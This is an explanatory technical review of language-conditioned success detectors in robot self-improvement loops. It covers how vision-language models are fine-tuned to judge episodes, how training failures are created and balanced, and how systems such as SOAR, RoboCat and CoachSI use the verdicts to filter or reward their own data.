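# Language-conditioned success detectors in robot self-improvement

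## What is a success detector, and what does a robot use it for?

A success detector is a model that takes an instruction and a recording of a robot's attempt to follow it, and returns success or failure, often with a probability. Robots that practise without supervision learn from the attempts judged successful. Success can be hard to judge. If the instruction is "put the carrot on the plate" and the carrot ends up on the rim with its tip hanging over the table, a generous observer would accept the attempt because the plate holds the carrot up, while a strict one would reject it because a nudge would tip the carrot off. If the only camera looks straight down, neither observer can tell whether the tip touches the table.

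Doubtful outcomes are common in real recordings. For one test of the detector presented in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a single person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets and found 65 ambiguous. The detector's rules count a dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and work on the wrong task as failures. These rules do not settle the case of the rim either, because whether a placement is "wrong" depends on what the person who gave the instruction meant by "on".

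A *policy* is the learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, and an *episode* is the full recording of one attempt at one instruction. In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to reproduce the actions in a set of example episodes, often ones in which a person steered the arm. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy makes attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher rewards. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Its developers pretrain it on large general datasets, little of which concerns robots. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a smaller, specialised set, here robot episodes with success or failure labels. A fine-tuned detector, such as Chen's, is a VLM that has had this extra training, while a frozen detector is a VLM that a team only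 prompts. Both are *language-conditioned*, meaning that the instruction is one of the inputs, so a single model can judge many tasks.

### Why a physical scene needs a learned judge

A simulator stores the position of every object in the scene, so it can easily compute whether the carrot is on the plate. The robot simulator ManiSkill includes this task, with a function that returns whether the scene is in a success state. *Juno* (2026), which presents a robot policy, reports results from 96 episodes of a simulated carrot-on-plate task and uses the benchmark's official evaluator to label each one a success or failure.

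A real table has no such record, but engineers can create one with extra sensors. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists several that engineers have used, including thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Each new task needs its own sensors, and the robot can learn only where someone has installed them.

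People can judge the recordings instead, which works well for a small experiment, but a large one produces too many. In *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), seven robot arms at Google practised around the clock. An episode took about 25 seconds, including the time to reset the scene, which comes to some 3,300 episodes a day for one arm and 23,000 for all seven. At five seconds per verdict, one person would need 32 hours to judge a day's episodes. The project collected nearly 800,000 episodes in 16 months. Smaller laboratories have a milder version of the same problem. A single experiment can yield hundreds or thousands of attempts, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), and research teams increasingly have a VLM judge them and treat its answer as the truth.

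### Once round the improvement loop

An improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a robot acts, something judges its episodes, and the policy trains on the result. The loop starts with a task, which may come from a list a person wrote or from a program that picks one to suit the objects on the table, such as a carrot and a plate. The policy then acts while cameras record, until it stops or runs out of time.

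The detector takes the instruction and the recording and returns a probability of success, such as 0.93. If that number is above a threshold, such as 0.5, the system counts the attempt as a success. Some systems first rewrite the instruction, because it describes an action while the last image shows a state. *RADAR* (2026), for example, is a system that collects robot data without human checking. When the command is to move the red object from the cloth to the table, a prompted language model turns it into a question about where the red object is, and a vision-language model answers that question from the final image.

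What happens to the episode next depends on how the policy learns. In imitation learning, accepted episodes join the training set and rejected ones don't. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) used this approach in a self-improvement loop on five robot arms, with a frozen VLM as the judge, in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*. In reinforcement learning, both kinds of episode stay and the verdict becomes the reward, 1 or 0. The policy retrains on this data and then collects the next round of episodes. No later step rechecks the outcome, so if the verdict was wrong, the error stays in the training data and the policy learns from it before collecting the next round.

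A robot can also try again when the verdict is "no," and a researcher can compare two policies by counting the "yes" verdicts for each.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can be wrong in two ways, and the standard measures distinguish between them. The table below shows 100 invented episodes of the carrot task. The carrot actually ended up on the plate in 40 of them.

| | Carrot on the plate | Carrot not on the plate | Total |
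|---|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 36 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 48 |
| Detector rejects | 4 (false negatives) | 48 (true negatives) | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted episodes that really succeeded, here 36 of 48, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the detector accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of real failures that the detector accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Those 12 failures are 25% of the episodes passed on for training, even though the detector judges 84 of the 100 episodes correctly.

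In an imitation loop, the four false rejections discard four good episodes, which one arm could replace in less than two minutes at the Google fleet's pace. The 12 false acceptances enter the training set under the instruction "put the carrot on the plate", and the policy trains to reproduce them. False rejections do a little more harm in reinforcement learning, because the rejected successes stay in the data with a reward of 0 and count against the actions that produced them. Some noise of that sort does little harm. *QT-Opt* (2018), a grasping system that learned from an automatic picture check, reached 96% grasp success. Its developers reviewed 28 of the recorded failures and found that 3 were good grasps the check had missed. They reviewed only grasps that the check had rejected, so they could not have found any false acceptances.

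Singh and colleagues explain that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections in reinforcement learning because the policy is trained towards whatever earns a high score. If the detector wrongly gives a high score to some odd arrangement of objects, training steers the robot towards that arrangement, and the mistake becomes more frequent as the robot practises. False rejections are not reinforced in this way. They therefore had a person check the situations to which their classifier gave the highest probability of success. This worked better than asking about the situations where the classifier was least certain, and it took only 25 to 75 questions per training run.

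When successes are rare, even a low false-acceptance rate can mean that many accepted attempts are failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested their detector on images from one robot whose data they had left out of its training. In the bottle-lifting task, 430 of 6,472 images showed a success. The detector missed 5% of those and wrongly accepted 1% of the failures. Because failures outnumbered successes fourteen to one, it accepted about 60 failures and about 409 successes, so roughly one accepted image in eight showed a failure. (The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the real share could be anywhere between 7% and 18%.) VLMs also tend to err towards false acceptance. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors, some general-purpose VLMs and others fine-tuned for the job, and found that the models' reasoning leans towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous.

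### From force sensors to written instructions

The first robots to train at scale on outcomes they labelled themselves practised only grasping, which a simple sensor can check. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed robot try to grasp cluttered objects some 50,000 times over 700 hours. After each try the arm rose 20 cm, and a force reading in the gripper supplied the label. They retrained the model in stages on this data, and the success rate rose from 8% for random grasps to 38% for grasps the trained model chose. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes about 800,000 attempts on up to 14 arms without any manual labels. A grasp counted if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. That reading often missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held, and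 compared the two pictures. These checks show that the gripper held something, but they cannot distinguish a carrot from a sausage, or the plate from the table beside it. An image classifier can, and Singh and colleagues trained one for each task, such as pushing a mug onto a coaster or draping a cloth, using photographs of good outcomes and a person's answers to the robot's queries.

Kalashnikov and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a single network for 12 tasks. For each new task, a user spent about half an hour filming pairs of a success and a near miss, such as an object next to the plate, and changed the lighting, objects and background between pairs so that the network could not rely on them. People kept labelling images from the robots' own episodes where the detector proved unreliable, up to about 5,000 images per task. The detector also received two side cameras that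 the policy did not have, because even a person often could not tell from one view whether the task had succeeded. It was told which task to judge by an ID number, however, so it could not use a sentence, and a thirteenth task required a new number and new labels. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, used sentences instead. Crowd workers described in their own words what happened in existing recordings, and a classifier learned to predict, from the first image, the last image and an instruction, whether the change between the images completes the instruction. An existing language model encoded the sentence, which helped with wordings absent from the training data. Because the classifier sees only two images, it cannot judge whether a drawer was closed *slowly*. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues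 (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, then fine-tuned a VLM to detect success, hoping that its general pretraining would carry over to new wordings and scenes.

### Progress scores and monitors

A success detector is easy to confuse with a progress score, which estimates how far along the task is. When the gripper holds the carrot just above the plate, a progress score should be high, but a success detector should return a probability near zero because the carrot is not on the plate. Chen makes this point about the fine-tuned detector in *RoboJev*, whose output is the likelihood that the task was complete at the end of the episode. A value of 0.5 therefore means doubt about the outcome, not a half-finished task. Reinforcement learning can use a progress score as a reward at every moment, whereas a detector gives one number at the end.

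A monitor checks for signs of failure while the robot is still moving, and some monitors do this using the policy's internal signals. *SAFE* (2025) takes the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a policy that maps images and language to actions, and condenses them into one number, the likelihood that the attempt will fail. The alert must come early enough for the robot to stop, backtrack or ask for help, so speed matters as well as accuracy, whereas a success detector can wait for the whole recording. Navasardyan and colleagues add that such monitors are tied to one policy and its architecture, while a detector that needs only the instruction and the recording can in principle serve any robot. That difference matters more in an improvement loop, because each round of retraining can alter the internal features that a monitor depends on.

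## How is a vision-language model trained to judge success?

Du and colleagues first tested Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind, as a success detector without fine-tuning it, and its accuracy on recordings from a simulated household was close to chance. They then fine-tuned it on human-labelled recordings. They called this method SuccessVQA, after *visual question answering*, and it gave later teams a format they could adapt to other models.

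### Questions, clips and raters

Training turns each judgement into a yes-or-no question about a short video. If the video comes with a task, the question follows a template, as in "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The same template is used for videos of a robot arm inserting gears. A third set of videos, recorded in everyday life by people wearing cameras, came with narrations instead of tasks, such as "The person is scooping the ice cream", so a frozen copy of Flamingo rewrote each narration as a question.

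For the simulated household and gear-insertion tasks, people watched the recordings and marked whether the task succeeded and at which frame. When raters disagreed about the outcome, the majority vote decided it. The team set the "point of success" at the median of the frames marked by raters who voted "success", which limited the effect of any one rater marking too early or too late. Every later frame also counts as a success unless the robot undoes the task, for example by pulling out a gear it has just inserted. The labels still contain some noise. In the simulated household, raters disagreed often enough that human judgement reached only about 88% *balanced accuracy* (the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures), compared with 50% for guessing.

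The team cut each recording into pieces of 211 frames, about seven seconds of video, and kept one frame per second. This produced eight-frame clips, the same length as those used to pretrain Flamingo. The correct answer for a clip is "yes" if it ends in success frames and "no" otherwise. A successful recording therefore often supplies "no" clips too, because its early clips show an unfinished task. The household data totaled 546,887 recordings and 1,421,111 clips.

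For the gear data, operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations of six tasks (inserting or removing a small, medium or large gear), and human annotators labelled every recording for all six. This produced failures as well as successes, because a video in which only the small gear goes in is a success for "insert the small gear" and a failure for "insert the large gear".

Du and colleagues used a version of Flamingo with three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some of its layers turn the frames into numerical features and feed them to a language model. The researchers trained these vision layers and froze the language layers, because they expected an unchanged language model to handle new instructions better.

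### From clip answers to one verdict

The model answers for each clip, but a robot system needs one verdict per episode, so Du and colleagues combined the answers using a different rule for each kind of task. In the gear tasks, the state of the scene shows whether the task is done, so they accepted an episode if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. Requiring the "no" excludes episodes in which the gear was already in place. In the household tasks, an instruction can ask for a behaviour that may leave no trace in the final scene, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, so they accepted an episode if the model answered "yes" for any clip.

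The household rule makes false acceptances more likely, because every clip is another chance for a wrong "yes". Suppose the model wrongly accepts 5% of failed clips, and an episode has three clips, close to the household average of 2.6. If the errors were independent, the rule would accept 14% of failed episodes. Errors within one episode tend to occur together, so the real figure would be between 5% and 14%. The rule also accepts an episode in which the robot puts the carrot on the plate and then knocks it off. The gear rule rejects that episode, but it also discards a real success whenever the model wrongly answers "yes" for the first clip.

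### A recipe from October 2026

Three years later, Chen's *RoboJev* introduced a 27-billion-parameter detector that judges the whole episode at once, so it needs no clip rule. Its input is the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from each of any other cameras. Chen trained it on 52,598 episodes, of which 28,170 came from RBM-1M, a collection of over a million robot recordings that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) released with *Robometer*, a model that scores progress. *RoboJev* is a single-author preprint, and Chen examined the published test sets while developing the model, so its results still need an independent check.

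Chen froze the vision encoder and adapted the language model, the reverse of Flamingo's treatment, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). A neural network stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with *W* + *sBA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices and *s* is a fixed scale. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Their shorter dimension, called the *rank*, is 32 here. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training would adjust 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 correction has 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. The adapter has about 233 million trainable parameters in total, under 1% of the model, and training took about 5.5 hours on seven H100 graphics processors.

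The model gives its verdict as a probability, without writing a sentence. At the position where the answer would begin, a language model assigns a raw score to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Chen reads off two of these scores, *z*₁ for "true" and *z*₀ for "false", and computes

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The offsets *b*₀ and *b*₁ have magnitudes of about 0.0001 and almost no effect. The temperature *T*, set to 0.9 using validation data, scales the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 in favour of "true" gives 0.90.

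Some detectors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that checks single steps of a robot's plan with and without this reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on executed steps from 80% to 83%, but increased the time per check from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

Fine-tuning on robot videos can erode what the model learned before. To limit this, Chen added a penalty to the training objective. For one example with label *y* (1 for success, 0 for failure), the loss is

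$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

Here *q* is the probability of success given by the model being trained, and *q*₀ is the probability given by the original model. The first term, the cross-entropy, grows as *q* moves away from the label, and *w* is the weight of the example. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *q*₀ and grows as the two move apart. Chen set λ to 1 and applied this penalty (*a* = 1) to the research datasets, about 71% of the episodes, but not to videos from the robotics community or recordings of the SO-101 arm, the robot the detector specialises in.

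When the penalty is on, the loss for a single example is lowest at *q* = (*wy* + *q*₀)/(*w* + 1), a weighted average of the label and the original model's answer. With a weight of 1, the optimum is 0.85 for a success that the original model scored at 0.7, and 0.45 for a failure that it scored at 0.9, just below the threshold of 0.5. The penalty therefore partly preserves the original model's tendency to accept failures, along with its general knowledge. Chen also trained a version without the penalty, which ranked episodes from unfamiliar laboratories less accurately, but each version was trained only once.

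*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model mostly on general data to protect its general knowledge. The mixture contained 49,000 examples of robot failures (6% of the total), 665,000 question-and-answer pairs about ordinary images, and 100,000 examples of locating objects. The fine-tuned model scored about 1.5% below a comparable general model on standard image-question tests.

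### Labels from other models

Chen used larger commercial models, rather than people, to label 10,216 of the training episodes, because community videos often carry no record of the outcome. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each estimated the probability of success from four frames, and Chen kept an episode only if both estimates were at least 0.9 or both were at most 0.1. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the episode and disagreed, Chen dropped it. The training target was the average of the estimates, so it could be 0.96 instead of 1.

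Requiring the labelling models to agree filters out errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. Navasardyan and colleagues found a shared bias towards "success" when evidence is ambiguous. If all the labelling models accept a carrot that hangs over the rim, the episode enters training as a confident success. The filter also removes doubtful episodes, so the detector doesn't learn from them, though a robot at work will keep producing them. The labelling models received four frames and the trained detector receives ten, so the extra frames can show a drop that contradicts the label.

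In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a large set of plain success-or-failure labels and a small set with written explanations, which are expensive to collect.

### Small classifiers on a frozen model

In the recipes so far, the verdict comes from the language model's own output. The other main design attaches small classifiers, called *heads*, to the model's internal layers. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, built such a detector on PaliGemma 2, a three-billion-parameter VLM. They first fine-tuned it with LoRA on robot data to answer "success" or "fail". Then they froze it, adapter included, and trained three heads attached at evenly spaced depths of the language model. Each head takes the internal features at its depth and returns a probability of success.

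A vote then combines the answers, with one vote for each head and two for the VLM's own answer. The episode passes if "success" gets at least three of the five votes. If the VLM answers "yes", the episode therefore passes when at least one head agrees, and if it answers "no", the episode passes only when all three heads disagree. On simulated test recordings from one camera, adding the heads raised accuracy from 86% to 91%. Grislain and colleagues suggest that different depths of the VLM hold different levels of abstraction, which the final answer alone does not use.

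Replacing the heads also takes little training. For real recordings, Grislain and colleagues kept the adapter from simulation and retrained only the heads on about 6,000 real examples. The new heads did better than heads trained on simulated data, or on simulated and real data together, but only about matched a larger VLM that had no robot training.

Liang and colleagues insert a learned marker after each frame of an episode. Small networks, called heads, use the features at each marker to estimate the progress so far and whether the task is complete. The features at a marker depend only on the frames before it, so the detector can give an estimate before the episode ends.

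### Where the failures come from

A success detector needs to train on failures, but robot datasets contain mostly successes because people record them mainly to teach policies. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes this imbalance in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations. Teams therefore collect or create failures, and every method of doing so can teach the detector something false.

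Failures of real policies come closest to what the detector will face. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, ran policies repeatedly from the same starting positions and collected both successes and failures. Their model picks which of two images shows more progress rather than detecting success, but the lesson about data carries over. A version trained only on successes scored 26% lower on pairs that set a success against a failure. Matching the starting positions keeps the model from relying on irrelevant differences in the scene, such as where a carrot lay at the start, instead of learning to judge the outcome. Chen's training set, for instance, includes 4,144 episodes from the DROID dataset that are all successes, and a model could lower its loss on them just by accepting anything that looks like DROID. Real failures also take robot time,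 can be unsafe to produce and need people to label them. Because they come from particular policies, a later policy may fail in ways that were not in the detector's training data.

A simulator can produce thousands of failures. Duan and colleagues altered successful demonstrations of 79 simulated tasks to introduce seven kinds of error: the gripper never closes, it lets go too early, the arm is out of position, it turns to the wrong angle, it does not turn at all, the steps happen in the wrong order, or the arm goes to the wrong object. The simulator's own success check helps to find the changes that make the task fail, so the labels are reliable. A detector trained on these seven errors may miss other kinds, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

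Pacaud and colleagues tested whether such a list is realistic. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failed episodes for each and found a mix of errors similar to their manufactured ones. This check covered only the simulator. They could not alter the motion in real recordings, so they changed the instruction or replaced the final image with the first one, making it look as if the robot had done nothing. Neither change can produce a failure during the motion, such as a carrot slipping out of the gripper. Trained on simulated failures alone, their model did better than its untuned version on one of three real-world test sets, about the same on another and worse on the third. Training on both kinds of data improved results on all three.

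A simpler method is to cut a successful recording short, before the carrot reaches the plate. Lee and colleagues use such clips as examples of partial progress on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen labels them as failures but warns that a truncated episode may still satisfy a short instruction. For example, a video that stops with the carrot in the air fails "put the carrot on the plate" but fulfils "pick up the carrot", so labelling it a failure for the second instruction trains the detector to reject a success. The cut can also come too late to remove the success, because, as Liang and colleagues noticed, operators in some datasets keep recording for several frames after the task is done. They inspected ten recordings per source to find where the task ends. Truncated clips also usually stop in mid-motion, so a detector could learn to reject any episode that ends with the arm still moving, and to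 accept a miss after which the arm withdraws neatly. Liang and colleagues also play part of a success backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

The remaining method changes the instruction paired with a video. Grislain and colleagues made half of their examples this way, pairing each recording with another instruction from the same family, such as "lift the blue block" for a video of a red one. The motion looks competent in both halves, so the detector must connect the words to the scene, but its training includes no fumbled grasps. It still recognised 89% of a set of simulated failures, most of them control errors such as missed grasps. That set contained no successes, however, so a detector biased towards "fail" would also do well on it. On real recordings, before any retraining, the same detector accepted only about 30% of the successes.

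A swapped instruction can still match what happens in the video. A video of a carrot going onto a plate also satisfies "put the vegetable on the plate" and "move the carrot". The simulated tasks that Grislain and colleagues used have 11 wordings each, and a swap between two wordings of the same task would label a success as a failure. The gear recordings avoid this problem because people checked every video against every task.

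### Balancing successes and failures

When one label is much more common than the other, a detector can score well by always giving the common answer. The way frames are labeled can create this imbalance. Liang and colleagues train on eight frames per recording and mark only the last as complete, so a model that always answered "not done" would be right on seven out of eight frames. They give the rare label more weight in each training batch to offset the imbalance.

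Chen does the same for each data source, with weights inversely proportional to how common each label is, limited to between 0.25 and 4. For a source with 900 successes and 100 failures, the usual formula (half the total divided by the class size) gives each success a weight of 0.56 and each failure a weight of 5, which the limit cuts to 4. The successes then have a total weight of 500 and the failures 400. Manufactured failures get a fixed weight of 0.5 because their labels are less certain. With the penalty on, this weight is low enough that the original model's score can outweigh the label. If the original model scored a manufactured failure at 0.9, the optimum for that example is 0.6, which the detector would accept.

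Balance between tasks matters as well as balance between labels. Du and colleagues trained one model on both inserting and removing gears, with five times as much data for insertion. Its balanced accuracy was 94–96% on insertion and 82–87% on removal, and they suspect the uneven data caused the gap.

Giving successes and failures equal weight in training also changes what the output means, because the scores then reflect a 50% success rate. If a robot succeeds on one attempt in ten, a score of 0.8 implies a probability of success of about 0.31.

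### One final frame or several

A single photograph of the final scene is the simplest input, and sometimes it is almost enough. For the gear task, Du and colleagues also had a simpler image classifier that judged success from the first and last frames, and adding more frames did not improve its judgments of episodes. A gear on its peg stays there and is visible, but the first frame is still needed to show that the gear was not there from the start.

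Other tasks leave less visible evidence at the end. When Chen gave the detector only the final frame of episodes from unfamiliar laboratories, its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.776. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so chance is 0.5. Even ten frames from a 20-second episode are more than two seconds apart, long enough for the robot to spill something or touch the wrong object without any frame showing it.

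Accuracy also depends on how the images enter the model. The detectors in *AHA* and *I-FailSense* take all frames and camera views pasted into one large picture. Pacaud and colleagues compared this with passing each image separately. With several cameras, separate images raised accuracy on executed steps from 74% to 83%, probably because each image kept its fine detail.

### One episode from recording to verdict

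Suppose a robot puts a carrot on a plate in a recording of 633 frames, about 21 seconds. Of five raters, two reject it because the carrot's tip hangs over the rim, and three accept it, marking success at frames 470, 490 and 560. The majority vote labels the recording a success, and the median of the three marks sets the point of success at frame 490. The 2023 method splits the recording into three clips of 211 frames. The first two end before frame 490, so their answer to "Did the robot successfully put the carrot on the plate?" is "no". The third ends after it, so its answer is "yes", and the training data doesn't record that two raters rejected the attempt.

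The 2026 recipe turns the same recording into one example of ten frames, spaced about 70 frames apart. The last three show the carrot on the plate, and the example is labeled 1. Cutting the video at frame 400, when the gripper still holds the carrot in the air, creates an artificial failure. Pairing the full video with the instruction "put the spoon on the plate" creates another. Both failures have the label 0 and half the normal weight.

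After training, the detector scores new, unlabeled episodes. Chen shows two in which an SO-101 arm had to place a ring on a wooden peg, chosen to illustrate the interface and not to measure accuracy. For the successful attempt, the score for "true" was about 4.9 higher than the score for "false", which the formula converts to a probability of 0.995. For the failed attempt, the score for "false" was about 3.4 higher, and the probability was 0.022. With a threshold of 0.5, a robot system would keep the first episode and reject the second. Using the front camera alone, without the final overhead and wrist views, the detector gave 0.988 and 0.026, so the verdicts did not change.

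## How do robot systems use the verdicts to collect and filter their own data?

A robot system can use a verdict in four ways: to choose or reset the next task, to filter episodes for imitation learning, to reward the policy in reinforcement learning, or to score one policy against another. Some systems use the same verdict for two purposes. If a "yes" both earns a reward and ends the attempt, a false "yes" puts an error in the training data and makes the robot start its next attempt with the previous task unfinished.

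### Choosing and resetting the next task

A robot that practises alone overnight needs a new task after every attempt, because once it has put a carrot on a plate, it cannot do so again until something takes the carrot off. Zhou and colleagues' self-improvement loop, SOAR, which ran on five robot arms, avoids this problem by pairing most tasks with a reverse. On one table, the arm could put a carrot, an eggplant or a lemon on a blue plate, or take any of them off. The team wrote a task list like this for each scene because CogVLM, the VLM they used, sometimes generated tasks the arm could not do when it was not given a list, such as opening a microwave door beyond the arm's reach.

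Before each attempt, the system checks which tasks on the list are possible. GPT-4 turns each instruction into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the carrot on the blue plate?", and records which answer would make the task possible. CogVLM answers the question from a photograph of the table, and GPT-4 converts the answer to true or false. A task counts as possible if the photograph shows it is not already complete, so this step is a success check at the start of the episode.

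Several tasks may pass the check. For each one, the system computes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of times the robot has tried task *i* and *N* is the total number of attempts at all the tasks that passed. It then picks the task with the highest value. Because *N* is the same for every candidate, the rule always picks the task with the fewest attempts. With an empty plate and 30 past attempts at the carrot, 25 at the eggplant and 12 at the lemon, the values are 0.37, 0.40 and 0.57, so the robot tries the lemon. Past successes play no part in the choice, and a task that the robot always fails gets as much practice as one it has mastered.

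The next round of questions starts from whatever the robot leaves on the table, so a failure needs no reset. If the lemon rolls away from the plate, the task "put the lemon on the blue plate" is still possible. Plexiglass barriers kept objects from falling off the tables overnight.

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses verdicts to reset scenes, but they come from image classifiers rather than VLMs. The policy, from Google DeepMind, takes a picture of the desired outcome instead of a sentence. The team trained the classifiers on demonstrations and on episodes from earlier policies, in which crowd workers had marked the moment, if any, from which the task counted as complete. Because the classifiers do not take an instruction, each new task needs its own labelled episodes.

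The RoboCat robots use a "policy pool", a set of policies in which some undo the work of others. If the classifier detects a fruit in the bowl, the system runs a policy that takes fruit out, and if the bowl is empty, it runs one that puts fruit in. For lifting tasks, the system runs the policies in a set order without checking the scene.

A wrong verdict at this stage mostly wastes time. If the classifier misses a fruit that is already in the bowl, the robot spends an episode trying to put it there. That episode can still do harm later, because its last frame shows a fruit in the bowl, and a detector that receives only that frame may label the episode a success.

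### Filtering episodes for imitation

Suppose SOAR has picked the task "put the lemon on the blue plate". An image-editing model called SuSIE uses the current camera picture and the instruction to generate a picture of the scene slightly further along, perhaps with the gripper around the lemon. The policy then has 20 steps to make the real scene match that picture. SuSIE generates the next picture from the new scene, and the episode ends after five pictures and 100 steps, which take 20 seconds. CogVLM then receives the last frame and the question "Is the lemon on the blue plate?" The episode joins the training set only if CogVLM answers yes. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune CogVLM.

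For each training example, the system takes a moment in an accepted episode, uses a frame from up to 12 steps later as the goal picture, and trains the policy to reproduce the actions that led from one to the other. This is called *hindsight relabelling*, because the goal is something the robot turned out to reach. The verdict determines only which episodes contribute examples, so the accepted episodes do not teach the policy what "on the plate" means. This matters because people who checked a sample of the accepted episodes found that 37% were failures.

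The arms practised for about 120 robot hours in ten scenes. The policy's original training data did not include three of the five table settings or 14 of the 19 objects. The number of successful episodes per scene ranged from 46 with a mushroom and a blue bowl to 2,056 with a green block, a red fruit and a wooden bowl. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the policy once for each scene, using a mix of the original data and the accepted episodes from that scene. They sampled the accepted episodes at ten times their share of the data.

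Mean success over the ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%. Success at putting the carrot on the blue plate rose from 40% to 70%. The team also trained one policy on the accepted episodes from all ten scenes and tested it on six tasks from three of those scenes. It succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the policies trained on a single scene's episodes and 33% for the policy before practice.

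These tests took place in the same scenes as the practice, so the gain does not show that the robot would do better at new tables. The published rates for single tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task. With so few trials, a change of 30 points on one task could be partly luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for an increase in all ten scenes.

RoboCat keeps failed episodes in its training data. To add a new task, people first steer the robot through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and the team fine-tunes a copy of the policy on them. The copy then practises on its own, and the team trains a new general policy on all its episodes, the demonstrations and the earlier training data.

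The verdict determines which goal picture accompanies each episode in training. A failed episode gets its own last frame as the goal. If the robot was meant to put an apple in the bowl but dropped it on the table, the episode becomes a correct example of putting an apple on the table. A successful episode can get either its own last frame or the last frame of another success at the same task, so the policy learns that pictures with the bowl in different places can represent the same task. If the detector wrongly accepted the dropped-apple episode, the episode could be paired with a picture of an apple in the bowl, and the policy would learn to drop the apple on the table when the goal is to put it in the bowl.

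Bousmalis and colleagues ran one round of this loop. They used the classifiers during practice but counted successes by hand for the final results. They report that the new policy did better on existing tasks and adapted more easily to new ones.

Both loops depend on judges that make mistakes. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop in simulated kitchens that used the RoboCasa365 benchmark's own test of task success, instead of a learned detector, to decide which episodes to keep. The robot worked on 18 multi-step tasks, and every policy was tested in kitchens where it had not practised.

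Tao and colleagues first tried plain self-practice, in which the policy acts alone and retrains on its own successes. Success rose from 47.4% to 51.9%, compared with 49.4% when the policy trained on the same number of extra samples from human demonstrations. The gain from self-practice was small even though the filter used the simulator's information, because a filter can only select from what the policy already does. On these tasks, the policy often completed one step and then stalled. When they restarted it from stalled states with the same instruction, 97% of the attempts made no further progress within 320 steps.

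CoachSI adds a frozen VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, as a coach. In one task, the robot has to put a croissant on a pan and then turn on the stove. At short intervals, the coach receives three camera views and a list of the steps, and picks the first incomplete step, which replaces the full task as the policy's instruction. The coach makes the same kind of judgement as SOAR's check before each attempt, but repeats it many times within an episode. It does not help decide which episodes to keep.

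If the simulator's check finds that the task succeeded, the system replaces the coach's instructions in the recording with the original instruction and adds the episode to the training data. The retrained policy works without a coach. Its success rate in unseen kitchens was 59.3% when the coach had read a text description of the simulator's state during practice, and 56.8% when the coach had received only camera images. The second result, a gain of 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 17.9), is a better guide to a real robot, which has no simulator state to describe.

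The coach helped because it led the policy to successes it would not have reached alone. A third of the 694 coached successes came from starting positions where the uncoached policy had failed. Restoring the original instruction was also necessary, since a policy that trained on the coach's step-by-step instructions reached only 51.7%. A physical version of CoachSI would need a learned detector in place of the simulator's check, and some failed attempts that it wrongly accepted would enter the training data. The published gains do not reflect the effect of these errors.

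### Rewarding the policy

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboFuME, a reinforcement learning system in which a fine-tuned VLM supplies the reward. The team tested it with a real robot arm on five tasks: folding a cloth, covering a wooden cube with a cloth, sweeping candies across a tray, putting a lid on a pot, and moving a pot from a sink to a drying rack. For each task, people recorded 50 demonstrations, 50 of undoing the task, and fewer than 20 examples of failure. The team added about 1,000 related recordings per task from BridgeData V2, a public dataset from another institution.

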